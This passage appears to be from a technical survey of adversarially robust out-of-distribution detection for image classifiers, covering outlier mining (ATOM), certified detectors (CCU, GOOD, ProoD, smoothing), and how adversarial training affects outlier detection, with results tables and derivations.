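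The results depended heavily on the dataset. For a classifier of German traffic signs, ALOE had an FPR95 of 0.7% under attack, against 25.9% for outlier exposure. Traffic signs look very different from the test outliers, so the two are already easy to tell apart. For CIFAR-100, ALOE's FPR95 was 92.0% under attack. On clean outliers it was 62.0%, slightly worse than the 56.5% for outlier exposure.

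Larger budgets were also a problem. At 4/255, half the budget common in CIFAR-10 experiments, ALOE's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 82.5%. As a classifier, ALOE was correct on 93.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, almost the same as an ordinary network, and on 84.0% of images attacked with a budget of 1/255, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on clean images fell from 75.3% to 71.6%.

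### Choosing which outliers to perturb

Most images in the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset look nothing like a CIFAR-10 class, and a network soon learns to reject them. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network with random outliers from it and scored 400,000 of them at epoch 30 of 100. The network already rejected the great majority with near-certainty, so further training on these outliers could improve it only a little.

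Their method, adversarial training with informative outlier mining (ATOM), chooses new outliers before every epoch. It uses an extra class for outliers, and the probability of that class is the detection score. The procedure for CIFAR-10 is:

1. Draw 400,000 random images from the outlier collection.
2. Score them with the current network and sort them from the most ID-like to the least.
3. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000.
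4. Train for one epoch on the ID images and the chosen outliers. In each batch, PGD perturbs half of the outliers within a budget of 8/255 to lower the probability of the extra class, and the other half stay clean.

The method skips the hardest outliers because some of them are not outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the tiny images, and near-copies remain in the collection even after researchers remove exact duplicates. Chen and colleagues skipped the 200,000 hardest for CIFAR-100 and none for house numbers, which hardly overlap with the collection. They chose these numbers using separate tiny images, not the test outliers.

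The objective is:

minimize over θ: average over ID pairs (x, y) of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · average over chosen outliers x′ of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p(K + 1 | x′ + δ) ]

Class K + 1 is the extra class, and λ is 1. Unlike ALOE, this objective does not perturb the ID images. The tests do not perturb them either, so the two methods' results are not directly comparable.

The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10. "Corrupted" means the attacker tries 75 versions of each outlier, with different kinds and degrees of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, and keeps the most ID-like one. The last column combines corruption with a perturbation of up to 8/255.

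| Training | Clean | Perturbed | Corrupted | Corrupted and perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Sehwag and colleagues' background class | 25.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| ACET, with tiny images instead of noise | 12.3% | 74.5% | 66.9% | 96.9% |
| Extra class, random outliers, perturbed | 2.7% | 44.3% | 42.3% | 65.2% |
| Extra class, chosen outliers, not perturbed | 1.9% | 99.9% | 30.6% | 100.0% |
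| ATOM | 1.7% | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |

The background class did much worse here than in its original test, probably in part because the attack now succeeded whenever the detector accepted an outlier, regardless of its predicted class. The training outliers and the network were also different.

The fourth and fifth rows separate the effects of ATOM's two components. Choosing outliers without perturbing them gave no protection against perturbation, however hard the outliers were. Perturbing random outliers gave some protection, and choosing the outliers as well halved the remaining error. Adversarial training therefore provided most of the protection against perturbation, while the choice of outliers mattered more against corruption.

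ATOM kept the classifier accurate, with 95.2% on CIFAR-10 against 94.4% for ordinary training, but training took 21 hours instead of 2.5. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps and five random restarts, its FPR95 on perturbed outliers rose from 20.6% to 26.9%. This was still far lower than ACET's 76.7%, though later researchers tried even stronger attacks. These FPR95 figures are averages across collections of outliers, and ATOM accepted 0.4% of the perturbed outliers in one collection of scenes but more than 52% in two others.

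It is less certain that using hard outliers made the difference. The evidence is clear on house numbers, where training on the hardest quarter of the outliers gave an FPR95 of 7.0% under perturbation and training on the easiest quarter gave 66.2%. But on CIFAR-10 the easiest quarter gave 21.9%, almost as good as ATOM's own choice and less than half the rate for random outliers. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the easiest outliers should have done worse than random ones. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

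The source of the outliers mattered at least as much as their selection. When Chen and colleagues replaced the tiny images with random crops of shrunken ImageNet photographs, ACET's FPR95 on perturbed outliers fell from 74.5% to 17.1% without any selection, and ATOM's fell from 20.6% to 7.5%. The hardest outliers in this collection were the best choice for every dataset, probably because the collection contained far fewer near-copies of ID images.

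Chen and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for choosing outliers. In their model, ID inputs have d features and follow a Gaussian distribution around a centre μ, with standard deviation σ in each feature. The detector accepts everything inside a ball, and nearly all outliers are farther from μ than

σ√d + σγ + ε√d

The first term is the typical distance of an ID input from the centre, and σγ is a safety margin. The last term is the farthest an attacker can move a point by changing every feature by ε. The detector's main task is to locate the centre accurately enough.

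This takes on the order of d/γ² ID examples when no outliers are used. Adding outliers that surround the data just beyond its edge reduces the number to about d/γ⁴, because a misplaced ball would accept some of them. If d is 10,000 and γ is √10, the requirement falls from about 1,000 examples to about 100, ignoring constant factors. Outliers much farther away do not help, since a misplaced ball rejects them too. ID images hidden among the outliers do harm, because a correctly placed ball is penalised for accepting them. Keeping only the outliers at a middle distance from the estimated centre removes most of the distant outliers and most of the hidden ID images.

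Using fewer ID examples can require far more outliers. In the general version of the theorem, the number of collected outliers needed grows like exp(Cγ⁴) for some constant C. In the example, that is more than 10⁴³ even if C is only 1. The number becomes manageable if the useful outliers are spread perfectly evenly around the data, but collected photographs are unlikely to be. The theorem gives a good reason to discard easy outliers and disguised ID images, but it does not guarantee that any real collection covers the edge of the data.

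Researchers still use outlier mining, though not always to find the hardest cases. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) applies it to datasets where some classes have many images and others very few. It selects a balanced mixture of outliers that resemble the common classes, the rare classes, or neither.

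## Proven limits on confidence around outliers, 2019 to 2026

ATOM held up well when Chen and colleagues attacked it in 2020, but it soon did much worse against a better attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked Chen and colleagues' own networks with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 used in training. For CIFAR-10, ATOM's AUROC fell from 99.6% to 8.6% on house numbers and from 93.7% to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 images. An ACET network for CIFAR-10 stayed above 80% on all four test sets, but one for CIFAR-100 fell to 2.1% or less.

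PGD can stall where a network's output is flat, so Meinke and colleagues started it from several points, including a low-contrast copy of the image, and added an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Because a better attack might still do more damage, Matthias Hein's group had been working since 2019 on guarantees that do not depend on the attacker's skill.

### What a certificate proves

For an outlier z, the quantity that matters is the highest confidence anywhere within the perturbation budget:

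M(z) = max over ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε and over classes k of p(k | z′)

An attack finds one point z′, where the confidence is at most M(z). A certificate is a proof that M(z) is no higher than some number c. If c is 30%, a detector that rejects everything below 40% confidence will reject every version of z within the budget, including those that no attack has found.

The same reasoning gives two limits on the AUROC. The guaranteed AUROC is the probability that a random ID input has higher confidence than the certified limit c of a random outlier. The true worst case lies between the two figures that researchers can compute:

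guaranteed AUROC ≤ worst-case AUROC ≤ AUROC under attack

A network without certificates has a guaranteed AUROC of 0%, because the only known limit on its confidence is 100%. The attacker in this setting alters only the outliers.

### Low confidence from density models

The first certificates came from Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), combines a classifier with two density models, one for ID inputs and one for outliers:

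p(y | x) = [ p(y | x, ID) · p(x | ID) + (1/K) · p(x | OOD) ] / [ p(x | ID) + p(x | OOD) ]

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. If r is the ratio p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD), the confidence cannot exceed (1 + K·r) / (K + K·r), whatever the classifier outputs. Training keeps the OOD Gaussians at least twice as wide as the ID ones. Far from the data, the ID density therefore approaches zero faster than the OOD density, so r approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. This avoids the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

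In an example with ten classes and one input number, both densities are single Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The limit on confidence is then 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4.

Meinke and Hein certify a whole ball of radius R by computing the ratio as if every ID centre were R closer and every outlier centre R farther away. For a ball of radius 1 around the point at distance 4, this gives a limit of 40%, although the limit at each point in the ball is below 16%. The certificate is valid but loose because it combines the ID density at one edge of the ball with the outlier density at the other.

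CCU's certificates were tested around 200 images of uniform noise. The test took the largest ball around each image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K, and attacked other detectors inside that ball. Every attack on outlier exposure found a point with higher confidence than the median in-distribution image. ACET resisted every attack on three of the five datasets and failed on 3.0% and 3.5% of the noise images on the other two.

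| ID data | Accuracy (ordinary network) | Clean AUROC, CIFAR photographs | Clean AUROC, uniform noise | Guaranteed AUROC, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.0% (97.1%) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% (94.4%) | 94.2% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.1% (76.7%) | 80.2% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

In the third column, the outliers are CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 images for the other two.

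The guarantees apply only around noise, which is an easy kind of outlier. They cover balls defined by an unusual measure, a Mahalanobis distance between pixel values, and a ball must be enormous to contain every change of 0.01 per pixel. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) converted the certificates to ordinary pixel budgets. The resulting upper limits on confidence around uniform noise were higher than the network's confidence on any in-distribution test image, so the guaranteed AUROC was zero.

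### Interval bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues computed limits for pixel budgets directly, using interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each input value with the range of values the attacker can give it, then calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer.

Take a two-class network with inputs (0.5, 0.5), a budget of 0.1 and a logit gap of 2x₁ − x₂. Both inputs can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The gap is largest when x₁ is as high as possible and x₂ as low as possible:

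2 · 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8

The smallest gap is 2 · 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the predicted class cannot change. The confidence is 62% at the original point and at most 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 69% anywhere within the budget.

For a single layer this limit is exact, but with more layers it can become loose. Suppose the network computes the same gap in two steps, as h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = 3x₁ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. The ranges are 1.2 to 1.8 for h₁ and 0.8 to 1.2 for h₂, so the limit on the gap is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 and the limit on confidence is 73%. Reaching it would require x₁ to be 0.6 in one unit and 0.4 in the other. The general rule for a layer with weights W, constants b and activation function σ is:

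upper limit = σ( W⁺ · previous upper limits + W⁻ · previous lower limits + b )

lower limit = σ( W⁺ · previous lower limits + W⁻ · previous upper limits + b )

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The rule works for any activation function that never decreases, including ReLU, and takes little more computation than running the network normally.

In an ordinary network the errors accumulate until the limits are useless, so Bitterwolf and colleagues made the limits part of training. Their method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), computes an upper limit on the logit gap between every pair of classes. If a is the largest of these limits, the penalty for an outlier is log(a²/2 + 1). Early in training a can be enormous, and the logarithm keeps the penalty from overwhelming the classification loss. When a is small, the penalty is close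 to a²/2 and still pushes the logits together.

Applying this penalty to all training outliers caused trouble on CIFAR-10, because the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images and included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A network that must have low confidence all around a picture of a dog will also lose confidence on the dogs it should recognize. GOOD therefore sorts the outliers in each batch by their penalty and exempts the hardest from the interval bounds. For these it penalizes only the logit gaps at the image itself. The results below are for a budget of 0.01, with CIFAR-100 images as the test outliers:

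| Share of outliers with interval bounds | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues preferred the 80% version for CIFAR-10. The house-number classifier needed no exemptions because house numbers look so unlike the training outliers. With bounds on all outliers and a budget of 0.03, it had an accuracy of 96.3%, a clean AUROC of 99.7% against CIFAR-10 images and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1%.

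Certifying outliers lowers accuracy less than certifying correct classes on ID images, because the network's output can still change steeply between real classes. The best comparable CIFAR-10 classifier with interval bounds around ID images had an accuracy of only 71.2% at a budget of 2/255. But GOOD's 90.1% only matches ordinary training of the same shallow network. Deeper networks reach about 95%, but interval bounds are too loose for them. On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues could not get GOOD's accuracy above 25%.

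### A certified discriminator beside the classifier

Meinke and colleagues solved the accuracy problem by certifying a second, smaller network. Their method, ProoD, trains a discriminator that estimates the probability that an input is ID, and combines it with an ordinary deep classifier:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, ID) · p(ID | x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(ID | x))

Even if an attacker drives the classifier's own confidence to 100%, the combined confidence is at most

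1/K + (1 − 1/K) · [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of p(ID | x′) ]

With ten classes and a certified limit of 20% on the discriminator, overall confidence is limited to 28%. The classifier needs no certificate, so it can have any architecture.

Training has three stages:

1. The discriminator, a network with five layers, learns to output high values on clean ID images. On outliers, the loss uses the interval upper limit on its output. One limit per outlier is enough, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes.
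2. The researchers add a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit. The first stage treats ID inputs and outliers as equally common, which makes p(ID | x) low even for many ID images, and Δ corrects for this.
3. The classifier trains with outlier exposure on the combined probabilities, while the discriminator stays fixed.

The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs come from ReLUs, so they cannot be negative. If at least one of those inputs keeps growing as an image moves away from the data, the logit falls and p(ID | x) approaches zero, so ProoD also avoids overconfidence far from the data. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which this failed and found none.

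The next table uses a budget of 0.01. The animal classifier distinguishes nine groups of ImageNet classes.

| ID data | Test outliers | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
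| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 97.3% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

Outlier exposure with the same classifier architecture had nearly the same accuracy as ProoD and a clean AUROC at most 1.3 points higher, but its AUROC under attack was below 1% in all four cases. ProoD's guarantees therefore come with almost no loss of accuracy or clean AUROC, but they are weak, with AUROCs close to chance or below it.

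The values in the last two columns are so close that better proof techniques could hardly raise the guarantees. Raising them much would require a better discriminator. Meinke and colleagues tried ten designs, and the larger ones did not help.

The guarantee disappears at a practical threshold. ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was at least 99.9% on every test set in the main comparison, so an attacker might get almost every outlier accepted. This is partly because of the constant Δ, which was 3 for CIFAR-10 and multiplies the odds that an input is ID by e³, or about 20. A certified limit of 20% on the discriminator's probability that an input is ID then becomes 83%, and the limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%. A smaller Δ would give stronger guarantees but worse detection of clean outliers.

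### Certificates from smoothing

Interval bounds become useless for large networks unless training keeps them tight. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, instead used randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier F. The smoothed classifier G averages F's probabilities over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. This averaging prevents the output from changing quickly:

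G(x + δ) ≤ G(x) + √(2/π) · ‖δ‖₂ / σ

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If p is the largest smoothed probability and exceeds 50%, their theorem limits the confidence to

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p), for every ‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.12 and p = 60%, the limit is 80% for perturbations shorter than 0.03. When p is above about 66%, the limit exceeds 100%, so it is useless. The limit is also useful only for very short perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.55, more than ten times the longest for which the theorem gives a useful limit at this σ.

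The theorem does not cover inputs with p of 50% or less, which include the outliers that the classifier handles best. Franco and colleagues gave these inputs a score of 0, treating uncertified outliers as if their confidence were certain to stay at zero, which can inflate the result. They also used upper limits for the ID inputs, so their "guaranteed AUROC" is not a lower limit on the worst case. ATOM scored 97.2% on this measure, but its AUROC was 44.7% under a pixel attack with a budget of 0.01. The two figures are compatible because the attack allows much longer perturbations, but the 97.2% provides little reassurance. The first inequality above holds for every input and could give proper limits. For example, an outlier with p = 20% cannot exceed 40% after a perturbation of length 0.03.

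Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Franco and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each input through the network, and the certificate still had a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The detector DISTRO places a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier to remove noise from the image in a single step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 95.5% and clean AUROC at 98.7%, while AUROC under attack rose from 64.2% to 83.2%. The guaranteed AUROC for pixel changes did not improve (59.5% against 59.6%), because the guarantee still came from ProoD's discriminator. The gain under attack may also be overstated, since the random noise in the denoising step makes gradient attacks less effective.

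Later researchers have used the same ideas for other purposes. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests diffusion-based smoothing at different noise levels and on tasks other than classification. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) turns the search for a worst case into a post-hoc detector, which perturbs each input to minimize its detection score and uses that minimum as the new score. The scores of outliers tend to fall further than those of in-distribution inputs, so the search helps separate the two groups, but it does not limit what an attacker can achieve. *Out-of-Distribution Data* noted in 2024 that robust detection methods generally lacked formal guarantees.

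### Outside the certified region

A certificate for a budget of 0.01 does not cover a change of 0.02. Researchers can recompute the limits for a larger budget, and the limits often weaken only gradually. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 images fell from 46.1% to 39.2% when the budget tripled to 8/255. Pixel budgets of this size still exclude many ordinary changes, such as rotating an image or blurring it heavily.

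Near-OOD inputs are especially hard to certify. GOOD's digit classifier separated clean handwritten letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, although it had never trained on letters. At a budget of 0.3, its guaranteed AUROC was 3.3% for those letters, compared with 99.4% for photographs. Attacks lowered the AUROC for letters to 53.8%, so the true worst case is between 3.3% and 53.8%.

Each certificate also applies only to one image and the images close to it. An average over a test set does not guarantee similar results on other kinds of outliers, even ones that look easy. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 22.5% on photographs of classrooms but 9.0% on smooth random noise. In use, the operator sees only the image that arrives. An attacker may already have altered it, and the operator cannot look up a certificate for the unknown original.

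## Whether robustness and outlier detection help or hinder each other, 2018 to 2026

If ordinary hardening already made a classifier better at rejecting outliers, the extra work of perturbing outliers during training and certifying detectors would be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector encouraged this hope by catching both adversarial examples and outliers with one score. Researchers have since tested whether adversarial training improves outlier detection and whether training on outliers makes a classifier harder to fool.

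### Adversarial training and clean outliers

*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) tested six detectors on two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially against PGD with a budget of 8/255.

Four of the detectors depend on the classifier. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector use its outputs or features, while outlier exposure and a similar method called Network Agnostophobia change its training. The other two are separate networks, so adversarial training of the classifier does not affect them. One is an autoencoder that flags images it reconstructs badly, and the other, Deep SVDD, fits a sphere around the features of the training images.

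The table gives FPR95 on clean outliers for the four detectors that depend on the classifier. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary classifier and the second for the adversarially trained one.

| Outliers | ODIN | Network Agnostophobia | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 28.2% → 77.9% | 15.6% → 55.2% | 8.9% → 9.4% | 18.5% → 71.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 17.8% → 65.3% | 25.3% → 61.4% | 10.8% → 63.5% | 23.4% → 68.7% |
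| ImageNet photographs | 24.7% → 72.8% | 22.2% → 58.6% | 7.3% → 46.0% | 31.1% → 68.6% |
| Internet photographs | 30.3% → 70.9% | 14.0% → 52.9% | 76.5% → 73.1% | 24.6% → 57.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.3% → 99.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 93.7% |
| Uniform noise | 12.1% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 99.9% |

Adversarial training made outlier detection much worse in most cases. Only the Mahalanobis detector improved, slightly and only on internet photographs, where it had already been failing.

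Song and colleagues blamed a change in the classifier's features. They plotted the last convolutional layer's features in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar inputs close together. CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the outliers in the ordinary classifier but overlapped considerably with them in the adversarially trained one. The plot alone is weak evidence because t-SNE can distort distances. However, the Mahalanobis detector measures distances between the features themselves, and its results on ImageNet and VOC12 photographs support their explanation.

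The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe may explain this. In the earlier example with two features, class A averages +3 in shape (standard deviation 1) and +0.1 in texture (standard deviation 0.02), and the attacker can change either by 0.2. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore the fragile texture, but texture may also be the feature that reveals an outlier.

The next table compares a detector that uses both features with one that uses only shape. The numbers are squared Mahalanobis distances to class A. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is about 6 for two features and 3.8 for one.

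| Outlier | Both features, clean | Both features, attacked | Shape only, clean | Shape only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 3, texture 0 | 25, rejects | 0, accepts | 0, accepts | 0, accepts |
| Shape 0, texture 0.1 | 9, rejects | 7.8, rejects | 9, rejects | 7.8, rejects |

Removing texture from the features makes the detector accept the first outlier even without an attack. It does not help with the second outlier, which both detectors already reject. In this example, adversarial training makes detection worse on unattacked inputs and gives the detector no extra protection.

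### What the attacks measured

Song and colleagues also attacked the outliers. Their attack had to get past the detector and put the image in a chosen class T:

minimize over x: λ · D(x) + cross-entropy between the classifier's output and T

D(x) is the detector's measure of how unusual the input is, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the detector. They ran between 100 and 1,000 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 and reported the best results from several values of λ. An attack succeeded only if it achieved both goals. The results for ImageNet photographs were:

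| Detector | Accepted, ordinary classifier | Attack succeeded, ordinary classifier | Accepted, adversarially trained | Attack succeeded, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.2% | 20.0% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 97.1% | 97.1% | 57.3% | 39.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.7% | 87.1% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder | 82.5% | 82.5% | 53.5% | 25.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 99.5% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 41.5% |
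| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.6% | 32.5% |

Adversarial training made it much harder to push an outlier into a chosen class. The fall in acceptance is less reassuring, because with the adversarially trained classifier, ODIN accepted 72.8% of clean ImageNet photographs but only 49.2% of attacked ones. An attacker who wanted the system to accept an image, whatever class it assigned, would have had more success with the clean photograph.

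The autoencoder shows the problem most clearly because the same detector was paired with both classifiers. It accepted 82.5% of the attacked images when paired with the ordinary classifier, and it would accept those same images just as often when paired with any other. The 53.5% acceptance rate with the adversarially trained classifier therefore cannot be the worst case. The attack probably fooled the detector less often there because it also had to push a more resistant classifier into predicting the chosen class.

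The results support only the claim that adversarial training makes targeted attacks that start from outliers harder. They do not show that it makes the detector robust. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with ALOE, adversarial training on in-distribution images alone also made clean outliers harder to detect, and the detector still accepted nearly all attacked outliers.

### Accuracy as a confounder

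Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate, which could explain some of the loss in detection. A less accurate classifier is usually less confident about in-distribution images, so a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of them also accepts more outliers. Separating the effect of lower accuracy from the other effects of adversarial training requires many networks with the same architecture but different training.

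In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers, none of them trained on outliers. They ran each classifier with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight sets of outliers, which ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Fifteen of the networks carry the label "adversarial training". One of these had a budget of 0, which makes it a useful control, because it went through the same procedure without any perturbation. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives the following averages over all the detectors and outlier sets:

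| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial, budget 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| Adversarial, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 87.3% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 72.1% | 85.9% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 63.9% | 80.3% | 65.5% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |

Detection got steadily worse as the perturbation budget grew. The other adversarially trained networks, whose training limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, showed the same overall trend. A limit of 0.05 had almost no effect, with an AUROC of 88.9%. A limit of 3, the length of a change of about 2/255 to every value in the image, lowered accuracy to 62.9% and AUROC to 79.9%.

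Accuracy fell along with detection, so the table alone cannot show whether detection got worse only because accuracy did. Comparing these networks with others in the study that had similar accuracy helps. A MoCo v3 network, which learned features without labels before a final layer learned the classes, reached 69.0% accuracy after 100 epochs. Its AUROC of 84.1% was close to the 83.4% of the network trained at 2/255, but its FPR95 was clearly better, at 50.3% against 59.0%. A MoCo v3 network trained for longer reached 72.8% accuracy. Its AUROC of 85.3% was slightly below the 85.9% of the network trained at 1/255, while its FPR95 was slightly better.

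The contrast is larger at low accuracy. A network trained on stylized pictures, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture, had an accuracy of only 60.2% but an AUROC of 84.7% and an FPR95 of 47.2%. The adversarially trained network with an accuracy of 62.9% had a worse AUROC, 79.9%, and a worse FPR95, 65.7%. Low accuracy therefore does not explain all the damage from large budgets, although this comparison depends on a single unusual network.

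A simple calculation also suggests that misclassified images are only a small part of the explanation. If a classifier is correct on a share a of ID images, its AUROC is exactly

AUROC = a · AUROC on correctly classified images + (1 − a) · AUROC on misclassified images

Krumpl and colleagues found that the two AUROCs on the right differed by roughly 10 points on average. Accuracy was 21.6 points lower in the network trained at 8/255 than in the original. The larger share of misclassified images alone would have lowered the AUROC by about 2 points, but it fell by 18.5, so most of the loss must come from changes in the detection scores.

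Misclassified images affect some detectors much more than others. For softmax confidence, AUROC was 90.7% on correctly classified images and 67.7% on misclassified ones. For a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. For GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, both were 89.7%. A fall in accuracy therefore harms softmax confidence most, and across the less accurate networks its performance was also among those that varied most steeply with accuracy.

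Higher accuracy does not reliably mean better detection either. Among networks less accurate than the original, most of them adversarially trained, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among the more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The most accurate network, from a newer training recipe, classified 80.9% of images correctly but had an AUROC of only 74.3%, worse than the network trained against attacks of 4/255, which was 17 points less accurate.

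Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found the same drop in newer networks from torchvision, a widely used software library, and explained it using the largest logits of ID and OOD inputs. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the newer recipe compressed the features and made the largest logits of ID and OOD inputs overlap more. With photographs of plants and animals as the outliers, FPR95 for a detector based on the largest logit rose from 30.6% to 77.5%. Adversarial training is thus one of several kinds of training that can make outliers harder to detect, and some of the others raise accuracy.

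### Raising or lowering the score before detection

A detector can also use small perturbations itself, when it receives an image. ODIN takes one step that raises the classifier's confidence:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log(softmax confidence))

Its designers expected this to raise the scores of ID inputs more than those of outliers. Perturbation-rectified OOD detection (PRO), the method in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moves in the opposite direction. It takes K small steps that lower the detection score g and keeps the lowest value it finds:

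xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − ε · sign(∇ₓ g(xₜ₋₁))

final score = min of g(x₀), g(x₁), …, g(x_K)

PRO keeps the minimum score because a step can overshoot and raise the score. Typical settings for CIFAR-10 used three to five steps, which together moved a pixel by less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image.

Whether a method raises or lowers confidence matters because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Suppose an ID image has a confidence of 99% and a near-OOD image 80%. Raising both might give 99.9% and 95%, which narrows the gap from 19 points to about 5. Lowering both might give 96% and 50%, which widens it to 46. The PRO paper explains ODIN's poor results on near-OOD inputs in a similar way. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, plain softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 53.1%, compared with 77.0% for ODIN and 38.2% for PRO.

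PRO's designers also expected adversarial training to help their method. If the average worst-case loss on ID images stays below B, then

average over ID inputs of [ min over allowed δ of softmax confidence at x + δ ] > exp(−B)

This follows because the largest class probability is at least the correct class's probability, which is exp(−loss), and the average of exp(−loss) is at least exp(−average loss), since the exponential function is convex. The limit is 90% when B = 0.1 but only 37% when B = 1.

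The limit guarantees little for a network that attackers can often fool. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 54.2% of attacked images. It gave the correct class a probability of at most 50% on each of those images, so its loss was at least 0.69 there and averaged at least 0.38 over all attacked images. The limit therefore cannot exceed about 69%. It also covers only ID inputs. PRO needs the scores of outliers to fall further than those of ID inputs, which the proof does not guarantee.

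### Was PRO's robust model adversarially trained?

The main test of this idea compared the standard CIFAR-10 classifier from the OpenOOD suite with a "robust" one called LRR. The next table gives averages over six sets of clean outliers. Generalized entropy is a softmax-based score that gives more weight to small probabilities. ViM combines features with logits, and ASH and SCALE modify the network's activations before computing the energy.

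| Detector | FPR95, standard | FPR95, LRR | AUROC, standard | AUROC, LRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 37.2% | 32.9% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Generalized entropy | 41.0% | 42.9% | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Energy | 48.2% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.5% | 30.0% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| ODIN | 63.8% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 66.8% | 87.9% | 74.9% |
| ViM | 31.7% | 54.9% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
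| ASH | 81.6% | 40.5% | 77.4% | 92.2% |
| SCALE | 71.8% | 44.4% | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| PRO with softmax confidence | 31.4% | 26.4% | 90.1% | 91.6% |
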